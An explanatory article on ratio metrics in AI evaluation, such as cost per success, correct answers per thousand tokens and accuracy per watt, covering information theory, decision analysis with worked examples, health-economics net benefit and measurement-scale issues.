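# Ratio metrics in AI evaluation: when capability per dollar or safety per unit of compute tells more than its parts

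## What ratio metrics are and what it means for one to add information

A ratio metric divides one measured quantity by another, as in kilometres per litre or the price of rice per kilogram. In the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), the numerator is usually some measure of how well a system performs, and the denominator is something the system uses up when it runs, such as money, text, electricity or computation. A system can often score higher simply by using more of these resources. *More compute, more capability*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a single benchmark score for an AI agent (a model that works through multi-step tasks with some autonomy) doesn't show how much computation the evaluators let the agent use. Scores alone also don't show how costs change. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate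 that the price of reaching a given benchmark level has fallen five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models has risen three- to eighteenfold a year.

A score here is a system's measured result on a benchmark or task, such as the share of tasks solved. A token is the unit of text, often a fragment of a word, that language models read and write and that providers bill by. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to work on a task, excluding the computation used to train it. The list price is what a provider posts per million tokens, before discounts. It differs from the provider's own cost, and buyers do not always pay it.

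*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of posted prices, records input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, a 15,000-fold range. But the price per token alone doesn't determine the price of a task, since a model that charges a tenth as much per token and writes ten times as much text costs the same per task. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) joined 21,024 posted prices to a scale of model capability and found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by roughly 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (0.51 in logarithms, with a wide interval of 0.11 to 0.89). The same data did not establish a decline in the price per completed task.

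### The ratios in use

Six kinds of ratio cover most of current practice.

- Score per dollar is the score divided by the money spent on the run that produced it: S / C.
- Cost per success is the expected spending on one correct answer when a buyer retries until an attempt succeeds: v = C / R, where C is the cost of one attempt and R its probability of success. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give this quantity its formal definition and call it cost-of-pass.
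- Correct answers per thousand tokens is the measure that Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write as E₀ = 1000 × P(correct) / E[T], where E[T] is the average number of tokens a model generates per problem, reasoning included.
- Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule divide average accuracy by average power or by average energy: E[acc] / E[P] and E[acc] / E[P × τ], where τ is the time taken to answer. Both come from Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*.
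- The price of a fixed score is the smallest expenditure x at which a system reaches a chosen target: min {x : s(x) ≥ target}.
- Safety gained per unit of compute is the improvement in some safety measure that a safeguard brings, divided by the extra computation it needs: (S with − S without) / (K with − K without).

The price of a fixed score amounts to a ratio with a constant numerator, though nobody divides anything to get it. Evaluators fix the score and read the expenditure off the score-cost curve, s(x) in the formula, which gives the score a system reaches as a function of what the evaluator spends on running it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, builds a taxonomy of metrics on this curve. Most published ratios of the other kinds describe a single operating point, meaning one budget, reasoning setting and software scaffold (the program around the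 model that gives it tools and instructions). The same model can have a different ratio at a different budget.

### Why a ratio cannot hold more than its parts

Anyone who has the numerator and the denominator can compute the ratio, so for them the ratio contains no information about the world beyond what is in the two numbers. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory.

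The theorem uses two quantities. The entropy H(W) measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome W, for instance whether a system will succeed at a customer's next task. The mutual information I(W; Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty, so I(W; Y) = H(W) − H(W | Y). Let N be the numerator, D the denominator and R = N / D the ratio. Then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; (N, D)).

*Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025), a set of university lecture notes, gives a two-step proof for any function of the data. Someone who knows N and D already knows R, so adding R leaves their uncertainty about W unchanged: H(W | N, D) = H(W | N, D, R). If they then forget N and D and keep only R, their average uncertainty cannot shrink: H(W | N, D, R) ≤ H(W | R). Subtracting both sides from H(W) gives the inequality. The argument doesn't depend on division, so it also holds for a weighted index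 or a difference. It holds for every outcome W, including ones that nobody has yet thought of measuring. It requires only that R be computed from N and D alone. If an analyst starts with accuracy and token counts and then looks up a list price, the price is a third measurement and belongs among the parts.

A ratio can lose all the information its parts give about a result. Suppose one system solves 20% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 80% at $4 per task, so both score 20 percentage points per dollar. Someone picks one of the two at random and gives it a single task. If we don't know which system was picked, the chance of success is 50%, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score and the cost identifies the system and reduces the uncertainty to about 0.72 bits, so the pair provides about 0.28 bits of information about the result. The ratio provides none because it is the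 same for both systems.

Such pairs occur in real data. On CogniLoad, a benchmark of logic puzzles in which a model must track changes to several people's attributes, Kaiser and colleagues measured 0.053 correct answers per thousand tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, and 0.052 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen answered 21% of the problems correctly, using 3,949 tokens on average, while Gemini answered 75% correctly, using 14,416. They also failed for different reasons. Qwen nearly always finished its answer but was usually wrong, whereas Gemini ran out of its token allowance in 23% of its attempts and was right in 97% of those it finished. A reader who saw only the two ratios would think the models were nearly identical.

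A reasonable objection is that the theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on which predictions an observer is able to make, and show that computation can increase it. In their example of an encrypted message, the ciphertext carries as much information about the enemy's plans, in Shannon's sense, as the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the decrypted version. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also attributes the theorem's odd consequences to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation.

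Division is a simple calculation, so providing the ratio helps only modestly. Still, few people can scan accuracy and token counts for 25 models and rank the quotients in their heads. Linear regression has a similar limit. It only adds up weighted predictors, so it cannot compute N / D from N and D, and giving it the ratio may improve its predictions even though the ratio contains no new data. This complicates any statistical test of whether a ratio adds information. In both cases, the ratio makes the existing data easier to use, but a more flexible analysis of the same two columns would not need it.

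### Four claims that "adds information" can stand for

A ratio can't contain more information than its numerator and denominator together, so calling a ratio informative has to mean something else. It could mean four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the ratio is more informative than the numerator alone or the denominator alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the ratio with both parts together. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example. METR's time horizon tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. If that length triples each year and the cost of running the agents on such tasks also triples, the agents stay at the same multiple of what human labour costs. If the cost grows fourfold instead, they become a third more expensive relative to people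 every year, even though the time horizon grows just as fast. You can't tell which is happening from the time horizon alone or the cost alone.

To support a claim of this kind, an evaluator has to show that both parts vary enough to matter and that the ratio leads to a different conclusion from each. Kaiser and colleagues can show that it differs from accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate on CogniLoad (76% and 75%), but o4-mini used 6,232 tokens per problem to Gemini's 14,416, making it about 2.3 times as efficient. That gap comes almost entirely from tokens, however, so token counts alone would have shown it just as well. *ThermoQA* (2026), a benchmark of thermodynamics problems, reports a larger gap. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's Opus used about 566 tokens per percentage point of accuracy and Gemini about 29, a twentyfold difference, though their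 accuracies were only some 6 points apart. The published figures imply accuracies near 94% and 88%, so the difference in accuracy changes the ratio by only about 7%, and the rest comes from token counts.

A ratio can also keep the pairing between cost and success on each task, which two separately published averages lose. Erol and colleagues compute cost per success for each problem before averaging. The invented figures below show what this preserves.

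| System | Task | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | $1 | 90% | $1.11 |
| A | hard | $9 | 10% | $90.00 |
| B | easy | $9 | 90% | $10.00 |
| B | hard | $1 | 10% | $10.00 |

Both systems average $5 per attempt and a 50% success rate, so dividing average cost by average success rate gives $10 per success for each. But a buyer who needs both tasks solved should expect to pay about $91 with system A and $20 with system B. Keeping each task's cost paired with its success rate also lets Erol and colleagues pick the cheapest model for each problem, which they couldn't do from averages alone. Per-task ratios therefore improve on the usual published summary, though they contain nothing that isn't already in the full table of per-task costs and success rates, as the data-processing inequality requires.

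Not every ratio has this property. Kaiser and colleagues' token measure is a pooled ratio, total correct answers divided by total tokens, so anyone can calculate it from the two averages. They chose that form because averaging task-level ratios can give too much weight to short, lucky successes. Someone who claims that a ratio preserves pairing therefore needs records for each task and evidence that the paired figure differs from the ratio of the averages by more than chance would produce.

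A stronger claim is that the ratio is a sufficient summary for some decision, so that a person who has it can ignore the parts. Tulsiani defines a sufficient statistic as a function of the data that turns the data-processing inequality into an equality. For example, if someone picks one of two coins with different known biases and tosses it many times, the number of heads is as useful as the whole sequence for guessing which coin it was. A ratio can meet a weaker condition and still be enough for a decision, as long as any two systems with the same ratio are equally good choices for the person choosing. The 20% system and the 80% system, which both cost $5 per correct answer, are equivalent for a buyer who wants only the lowest expected cost and can check answers cheaply and retry at will, but not for a buyer who gets one attempt.

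METR describes when a single metric taken from the score-cost curve is sufficient. The score at a fixed budget is sufficient for most purposes if the curve levels off early. The cost of reaching a fixed score would be sufficient if each new generation of models reached every score at the same fraction of the old cost, but METR sees some reason to doubt this, because new models tend to reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached however much was spent.

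To test whether a ratio is sufficient for a decision, an evaluator states the decision and then looks for two systems with equal ratios where the decision-maker would prefer one to the other. A single such pair disproves sufficiency. On CogniLoad, MiMo-7B-RL solved 6% of the problems and Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 46%, yet both produced about 0.03 correct answers per thousand tokens because MiMo-7B-RL wrote far less. Anyone who cares about getting answers right would prefer Phi-4-reasoning-plus. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, avoids division largely for this reason. Its combined score is accuracy minus a logarithmic penalty on length, set so that models are not rewarded for short wrong answers.

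The last possibility is that the ratio is more stable across settings than the quantities it comes from. METR's human-relative cost, the human expenditure needed for a score divided by the agent's, shows how this could happen. If an agent reaches every score at a tenth of the human cost, both costs rise as the target gets harder, but their ratio stays at ten. The ratio is constant only if the two score-cost curves differ by a constant factor in cost, which has to be checked empirically and may well be false.

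Kaiser and colleagues tested stability by asking whether models keep their rank order from one benchmark to another. With 14 open models and four benchmarks, the median rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.644 for correct answers per thousand tokens and 0.343 for accuracy. This suggests that the ratio is more stable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The intervals are wide, and for one of the six pairs of benchmarks, accuracy carried over better than efficiency. Between CogniLoad and ProofWriter, a benchmark of logical proofs, average token count alone correlated at 0.622, compared with 0.679 for the ratio, so the ratio's stability may mostly reflect how wordy each model is. Showing convincingly that the ratio is stable would require comparing it with both of its parts over many settings and putting an interval on the difference.

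### What independent measurement means

All of this assumes two independent measurements, meaning that each part has its own instrument, the evaluator observes both on the same runs, and neither is inferred from the other. Saad-Falcon and colleagues do this for accuracy per watt. For each combination of query, model and hardware, they grade answers by exact match or with a judge model and read power from the device's own sensors. Erol and colleagues multiply logged tokens by a list price, which is also acceptable because the token count comes from the log and the grade comes from the answer.

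A ratio can fail to add information without the evaluator noticing. Suppose an evaluator has no power meter and assumes the same number of joules per token for every model. Accuracy per joule will then rank the models exactly as accuracy per token does, so the energy figure adds only a new unit. An evaluator might also take the score from a run at a high reasoning setting and the cost from a run at the default one. If the system in the earlier example, which scores 80% at $4, has a default setting that costs $1, mixing the two gives 80 points per dollar. That is four times the true figure of 20, and it describes a configuration nobody can run.

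Two quantities can be measured independently and still be correlated. Height and weight are measured with separate instruments, even though tall people tend to weigh more. Scores and spending are usually correlated too, but the correlation can be positive or negative. Extra computation can help a model find the answer, while hard problems lead to long attempts that still fail. Among the answers that models finished, Kaiser and colleagues found that incorrect ones were on average 1.23 times as long as correct ones. In *ThermoQA* the correlation between tokens and accuracy was positive but weak, rising from 0.07 on the easiest tier to 0.29 on the hardest.

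Some correlation between a ratio's two parts comes from the test itself. Kaiser and colleagues limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens, including the prompt. Such a limit affects both parts, because it caps the token count and turns an unfinished attempt into a wrong answer. The two are still measured separately, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's low ratio is partly due to the limit rather than the model. This is why Kaiser and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the completion rate, accuracy and average length alongside the ratio.

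## Deciding what the ratio is for

Whether to divide a score by its cost depends on the decision someone will make with the result. Cost per success suits a buyer who can retry until an answer is right, but it can favour the wrong model when the buyer gets only one attempt.

### Deriving cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R. The buyer pays C whatever happens. With probability 1 − R the attempt fails, and the buyer starts again with the same expected spending v still ahead. This gives

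v = C + (1 − R) × v,

and solving for v gives v = C / R. Put differently, the buyer needs 1 / R attempts on average and pays C for each.

The formula holds only if a failure puts the buyer back at the start. Every attempt must have the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts, and a failed attempt must do no damage. The buyer must be able to keep trying for as long as it takes, and to tell, for free and without error, whether an attempt has succeeded. They must also care only about average spending, not about a small risk of a very large bill. Attempts may differ in cost, as long as C averages over failures as well as successes.

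A benchmark score is a poor guide to the chance that a retry will work. A model that scores 50% may have an even chance on every task, or it may solve half the tasks every time and the other half never, in which case retrying achieves nothing. AlphaCode, DeepMind's model for programming contests, fell between these extremes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2025), as quoted by METR, puts its accuracy at over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If each attempt had had the same chance of success on every problem, 15% after 1,000 attempts would have meant near-certain success after a million. AlphaCode must therefore have had almost no chance of solving many of the problems, even with many retries.

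### One pair of models, several decisions

Suppose a hypothetical model A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, so its cost per success is $2. Model B costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so its cost per success is $5.56. If the buyer can check answers for free and retry at will, A is the better choice. This is true however valuable a success is, because either model will eventually succeed with enough retries.

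Checking usually costs money, though, such as a reviewer's wages. If each check costs k, the cost per success becomes (C + k) / R, or $2 + 2k for A and $5.56 + 1.11k for B. For each success, the buyer checks A's work twice on average and B's 1.11 times, so checking adds more to A's cost. The two models cost the same when k is $4, and B is cheaper above that. For a reviewer paid $60 an hour, $4 covers four minutes of checking.

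Checks are also imperfect. Suppose the buyer's check accepts every right answer but also accepts one in ten wrong answers. About 9% of the answers accepted from A will then be wrong, compared with about 1% of those from B. If the check is free, A still costs less per accepted answer, at $1.82 against $5.49 for B. But B becomes the better choice once an undetected mistake costs the buyer more than about $46.

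For a buyer with a single attempt, the expected gain is the value of a success, V, multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost. That is 0.5V − $1 for A and 0.9V − $5 for B, so B is better when a success is worth more than $10. Many buyers can retry a few times but not indefinitely. The table shows the results for buyers who stay with one model, check each attempt at no cost and stop at the first success.

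| Attempts allowed | A: chance of success | A: expected cost | B: chance of success | B: expected cost | B is better if a success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1.00 | 90% | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | 75% | $1.50 | 99% | $5.50 | $16.67 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $1.75 | 99.9% | $5.55 | $30.65 |
| 4 | 93.75% | $1.88 | 99.99% | $5.56 | $58.97 |

Extra attempts help A more because A has more failures to correct. As the number of attempts grows, the value in the last column rises without limit, so with unlimited attempts A is better at any value, which agrees with the cost per success.

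A buyer who can use both models can also try A first, and B only if A fails. This succeeds 95% of the time at an average cost of $3.50. A buyer who only ranked the models by cost per success would miss this option, because B's ratio is worse than A's.

Many organisations would have a person finish the job when the model fails. METR describes a measure of this kind from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The model tries once, an expert reviews the result, and a person does the work if the result isn't good enough. If the person's work costs H, the expected total cost is C + k + (1 − R)H. The buyer pays for one review with either model, so the cost of reviewing doesn't affect the choice. B is cheaper when H is more than $10.

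### Cost-of-pass with a human fallback

For each problem, Erol and colleagues find the model with the lowest cost-of-pass, their term for cost per success, and call that minimum the frontier cost-of-pass. If no model ever solves the problem, the minimum is infinite, so they add a human expert to the options. They assume a qualified expert is almost always right, so they treat the expert's cost-of-pass as the pay for the time the problem takes. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they estimate 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or about $58 per question. For AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, they use $20 per problem, the top of their estimated range.

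They tested ten models released between May 2024 and January 2025, running each eight times on up to 128 problems from each of six datasets. Three models were lightweight (less than $1 per million tokens), three were large general-purpose models, and four were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The datasets were two-digit addition, grade-school word problems (GSM8K), a test of social bias (BBQ), GPQA Diamond, and two sets of competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2024).

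On two-digit addition, even the weakest model was right 89% of the time, so the models' prices determined which was most cost-effective. A correct sum cost about $0.00005 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and $0.019 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, nearly 400 times as much. On AIME, the reasoning models were more cost-effective. With the expert as fallback, OpenAI's o3-mini cut the average cost of a correct answer from $20 to $2.03, while the three lightweight models cut it only to between $10.67 and $15.33. Without any reasoning models, the lowest achievable cost on AIME would have been about five times as high. But o3-mini was also the cheapest single model on GSM8K, which Erol and colleagues class as a basic task.

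The AIME figures can't be read as C / R for the whole dataset. Llama-3.1-8B cost about $0.0002 per attempt and was right 12.5% of the time, while o3-mini cost about $0.02 and was right 77% of the time. Dividing average cost by average success rate makes Llama more than ten times cheaper per correct answer, but with the expert as fallback, o3-mini is more than seven times cheaper. The ranking reverses because the expert charges $20 a problem, so handing over even one problem in ten adds $2 to the average. On AIME, the comparison therefore mostly measures how many problems a model can solve at all.

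The expert's fee sets the price of a failure, and someone has to choose that fee. When Erol and colleagues used Indian pay rates instead of American ones, the fee for an AIME problem fell to $4.55 and o3-mini's figure dropped to $0.49. Their main conclusions held, but the results shifted slightly towards lightweight models because failures cost less to fix.

Erol and colleagues also tested three inference-time techniques on the lightweight and large models. Self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its answer, lowered the frontier cost by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ, but did not lower it on the other four datasets. TALE-EP, in which a model estimates how many tokens it needs and tries to stay within that budget, lowered the frontier cost by two thirds on GSM8K and by half on GPQA Diamond, but by less than 2% on addition and MATH-500. Majority voting, which takes the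 most common answer from three or four attempts, brought no gain on any dataset.

The result for voting follows from the formula. A vote among three attempts costs 3C and can be right only if at least one attempt is right, which has a probability of at most 3R. Its cost per success is therefore at least 3C / 3R, or C / R, so a buyer who can recognise a right answer does at least as well by retrying. But people use voting mainly when they can't recognise a right answer, and cost-of-pass leaves that situation out. Erol and colleagues add that voting could look much better if time were the main concern, because the attempts can run in parallel.

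The same assumption lets a random guesser win. Erol and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to pick options at random on GPQA Diamond, and its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real contender. On a question with four options, a guesser needs four attempts on average, and each costs almost nothing. Someone who could check every guess for free would get the answer very cheaply, but they would hardly need a model. Erol and colleagues suggest excluding such guessers, shuffling the options to see whether a model answers consistently, requiring several successes in a row, or charging for failed attempts. They acknowledge that their main results leave out the costs of checking, waiting and using tools.

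### When a low success rate is still a practical capability

In computer security, the person retrying may be an attacker, so a lower cost per success means a greater threat. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. Evaluators estimate it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful ones. On one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, the success rate was 4.16% at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success.

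A model that succeeds on 1.7% of attempts may have the ability but show it inconsistently, whereas a person who failed that often would probably lack the skill. If another attempt is cheap, the main remaining obstacle is money, and Irregular argues that many attackers could afford sums like these. It concludes that such a challenge "should be treated as practically solved".

That conclusion depends on the attacker. Irregular has in mind people with modest resources who can go after many targets, try repeatedly, suffer little when they fail and need only an occasional success. C / R roughly describes their situation. It fits much less well when someone wants to get into one particular well-defended system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close off the route. Irregular says the chance of success within a few attempts may then matter more than cost, so the single-attempt comparison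 is the better guide.

Even for a patient attacker, the average cost per success can be a poor guide to what a fixed budget will buy. If attempts are independent, $1,000 covers 262 runs at $3.81 each, and a 1.7% success rate gives about a 99% chance of at least one success. At $40.18 a run, the same budget covers only 24 runs, and a 4.16% success rate gives about a 64% chance. The expected cost per success is below $1,000 in both cases, but the attacker would fail about one time in three on the more expensive challenge.

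The amounts also depend on how long evaluators let a failing run continue. Successful runs on the two challenges cost $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue until it hits the step limit. Irregular set this limit at 100 steps on the cheaper challenge and 1,000 on the other. Nearly all of the $965 therefore pays for failed runs, and a different limit would probably change the figure for the same model. Success rates this low also tend to rest on a handful of successes, which makes the cost per success uncertain. Irregular warns that live systems have defences its tests may lack, and that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year.

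If a model never succeeds, evaluators can't compute the ratio. Irregular asks them to report how much they spent before giving up, because a failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than a failure after $2.

### Average and incremental ratios

Cost per success is an average ratio because it divides total spending by total successes. A buyer choosing between two models for a single attempt needs an incremental ratio instead, which is the extra cost of the more expensive model divided by the extra successes it brings. Going from A to B costs $4 more per task and raises the success rate by 40 percentage points, so each additional success costs $4 / 0.4 = $10.

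A buyer for whom a success is worth $8 does better with A, which has an expected gain of $3, than with B, which has an expected gain of 0.9 × $8 − $5 = $2.20. B's average cost of $5.56 per success could mislead the buyer, because it is below $8 and B would be worth buying if A weren't available. But that average includes the successes that A would have delivered for $1, and the additional ones cost $10 each, which is more than they are worth. Medical screening has the same problem. Repeating a cheap test many times can keep the average cost per detected case modest, even though the last repetition finds almost nobody and costs a great deal for each case it adds.

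Health economists call this measure the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund have used it routinely for decades, according to *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit* (Paulden, 2020). The agencies compare the extra cost per unit of health with a threshold, the most they will pay for that unit.

The incremental ratio is misleading when an option is better or worse in every respect. A model that costs $0.50 and succeeds 60% of the time is $0.50 cheaper than model A and has a success rate 10 points higher, so the ratio is −$5. A model that costs $1.50 and succeeds 40% of the time also has a ratio of −$5 relative to A, although the buyer should switch to the 60% model and avoid the 40% one. If two models have almost the same success rate, the trivial difference can make the ratio enormous, and if their success rates are equal, the ratio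 is undefined.

### Subtracting the cost instead

Net benefit avoids these problems by assigning a dollar value to success and subtracting the cost. For a single attempt it is V × R − C, as in the comparison of A and B above. Health economists usually write the difference between two options as λΔE − ΔC, where λ is the value of one unit of health, ΔE the extra health and ΔC the extra cost. A positive result means the new option is worth adopting. If a success is worth $20, switching from A to the 60% model gains $2.50 per task, and switching to the 40% model loses $2.50.

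Eckermann (2024), in *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria*, lists this correct sign as an advantage of net benefit over incremental ratios. Net benefit can also be used when the difference in effect is zero, and an analyst can calculate it separately for each option and pick the highest, without comparing options in pairs. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Contemporary Advanced Prostate Cancer Treatment Sequences* compares many treatments and reports net benefit partly for this last reason.

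There is also a statistical reason for the approach. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, argued that confidence intervals around cost-effectiveness ratios have theoretical flaws that make them unsuitable in many situations, and proposed net health benefit as a replacement. Net health benefit, E − C / λ, is measured in units of health. It is the health gained (E) minus the health that the same money could have bought (C / λ). Paulden goes further and calls reporting incremental ratios unnecessary.

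METR describes a similar quantity for AI agents, the expenditure-adjusted score. It is the score that would leave you equally well off if you could have it for free, compared with using the agent and paying for it. METR defines it with a utility function U(s, x), which gives the value to the user of a score s reached at an expenditure x:

U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x).

Taking the maximum means METR judges each agent at the spending level that gives it the highest adjusted score. If every success is worth the same amount V, the adjusted score ŝ is the score minus x / V, which has the same form as net health benefit. With V at $20 and one attempt each, A's adjusted score is 0.50 − 1/20 = 0.45 and B's is 0.90 − 5/20 = 0.65. Paying $5 for B is then as good as having a free model that succeeds 65% of the time.

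An evaluator can add other prices in the same way. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives each query a reward of

r = −(C + λ_L × L + λ_E × error + λ_A × abstention),

where L is the waiting time in seconds, and "error" and "abstention" equal 1 if the model makes a mistake or declines to answer, and 0 otherwise. The λ terms are prices. The price of error, for example, is the most that a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer.

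Pricing errors and abstentions separately matters because an abstention often does less damage than a confident error. Suppose A gets 10% of queries wrong and abstains on 40%, while B gets 10% wrong and never abstains. With an error priced at $100, an abstention at $5 and waiting time ignored, a query costs $13 with A and $15 with B. If all of A's failures were errors, a query would cost $51 with A, but its cost per success would still be $2.

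### Who sets the value of a success?

The main objection to net benefit is that someone has to decide what a success is worth, and people can reasonably disagree. METR presents its adjusted score as an option for evaluators who are willing to be opinionated about this trade-off. C / R can be calculated without any such opinion, which is an advantage for a published benchmark whose readers have different uses in mind. For example, a hospital and a student may put very different values on a right answer to the same question.

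Health economists have debated this question for decades without settling it. They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. One school sets the threshold, the most a health system should pay per QALY, from the services the system gives up to fund a new treatment. Eckermann argues that the right comparison is with the best alternative use of the money, and he calls the resulting threshold the health shadow price. Applied to the same British data from 2013, the first method gives a threshold of £12,713 per QALY and Eckermann's gives £1,729. A treatment that produces one QALY for £10,000 therefore has a net benefit of +£2,713 under the first threshold and −£8,271 under the second, even though the evidence about the treatment is the same.

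The value of each success can also depend on the overall success rate. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, since a fully reliable system may need no supervision. Multiplying the success rate by a constant V treats the two improvements as equal.

Evaluators can often avoid choosing a value for a success by showing how the decision depends on it. *Advantages of the net benefit regression framework for trial-based economic evaluations* recommends this for medical trials, because analysts don't know what the decision-maker is willing to pay. For A and B with a single attempt, neither model is worth running if a success is worth less than $2, A is the better choice between $2 and $10, and B is better above $10. Many readers can then choose with only a rough estimate of what a success is worth to them.

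The limits of $2 and $10 depend on measured costs and success rates, which are uncertain. Health economists show this kind of uncertainty with a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains that the curve gives the probability, based on the data, that a new treatment is cost-effective at each possible threshold. For AI models, an evaluator could resample the test runs many times and record how often B beats A at each dollar value a buyer might place on a success. If B won in 55% of the resamples at $12 and in 98% at $30, a buyer who values a success at $30 could choose B with some confidence, but a buyer who values it at $12 would have good reason to ask for more test runs.

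## Measuring the numerator on a scale that can be divided

Before dividing a score by a cost, an evaluator needs to know whether a score of zero means that the system achieved nothing. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they represent. An ordinal scale, like the hardness scale for minerals, records only order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. An interval scale also has equal units, but its zero is a convention. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit by x′ = ax + b, and the added constant b changes the ratios between temperatures. "Twice as hot" therefore has no meaning on either scale, since 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F. On a ratio scale, such as length or a count of apples, only the unit can change, x′ = ax. Zero stays where it is, and a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also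 twice as long in centimetres.

Stevens offers a simple test. If you can add a constant to every value and the scale still serves its purpose, it isn't a ratio scale. For a score s and a cost C, adding a constant b gives

(s + b) / C = s / C + b / C.

The extra term b / C is larger for cheaper systems, so setting the zero too low makes cheap systems look better than they are.

### Correcting for guesses

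Suppose model A scores 40% on a four-option multiple-choice test for $1, and model B scores 70% for $2. A leads by 40 points per dollar to 35. But anyone who picks options at random will average 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is s = k + (1 − k) / 4, which gives

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75.

A's corrected score is 20% and B's is 60%, so B now leads with 30 points per dollar to A's 20. Removing the 25 points that guessing earns lowers A's ratio by 25 points per dollar and B's by only 12.5. The same correction gives the random guesser from the previous section a score of zero.

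The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can always rule out two options and guesses between the other two will score 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers.

Whether to correct for guessing depends on what the user would do without the model. A user who could guess for free gains 15 points from A and 45 from B, so 25% is the natural zero. If the user would otherwise leave the questions unanswered, and a right answer is worth the same however the model arrived at it, the raw score is the better measure.

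Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the right treatment of data depends on the question. They retell a story about a professor accused of selling unusually low football shirt numbers to first-year students. Shirt numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them to test the accusation, and the result makes sense. Velleman and Wilkinson also note that percentages don't fit Stevens's types well, because both ends are fixed. They object to using scale types to forbid certain calculations, but this doesn't affect the comparison of A and B, because the winner there does change with the choice of zero.

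Some comparisons don't require a scale with a true zero. An interval scale is enough for the incremental ratio of the previous section, because the zero cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Going from A to B adds 30 raw points or 40 corrected points for the extra dollar, and those two figures differ only in their unit. Comparing the price of reaching a fixed score requires only an ordinal scale, because a system that reaches the target still reaches it after any rescaling that preserves order.

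### Which numerators can bear division

The share of tasks solved has a true zero when treated as a count of finished work. A system that solves 60 tasks has finished twice as many as one that solves 30. Dividing by cost makes sense if the tasks are the work someone wants done and each is worth about the same.

The share of tasks solved, used as a measure of ability, depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an older model costs $1 per task and solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while a newer model costs $1.20 per task and solves 95% and 50%. On a benchmark with nine easy tasks for every hard one, the older model scores 82% and the newer one 90.5%, so the older model gets more points per dollar, 82 compared with about 75. If half the tasks are hard, the older model scores 50% and the newer one 72.5%, so the newer model gets more points per dollar, about 60 compared with 50.

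Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, examined how the questions in 25 popular benchmarks are spread over the range of difficulty. In 10 of them, matching an even spread would mean moving questions by an average of at least a tenth of the full range. They defend the even spread only as a default for evaluators with no particular mix of difficulties in mind. They also show that if a model improves only at difficulties where the benchmark has no questions, its score may not change, however often the evaluator repeats the test. If the score stays the same and the improved model costs more to run, its score per dollar will fall.

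Capability indices combine many results into one number and have an arbitrary zero. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with the simplest form of item response theory, the statistical method behind many such indices. It sets the probability of a right answer at σ(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so by Stevens's test this isn't a ratio scale. If one model has an index of 140 at $1 and another has 150 at $2, the first has more points per dollar, 140 to 75. Subtracting 135 from both indices is just as legitimate, and it puts the second ahead, 7.5 to 5.

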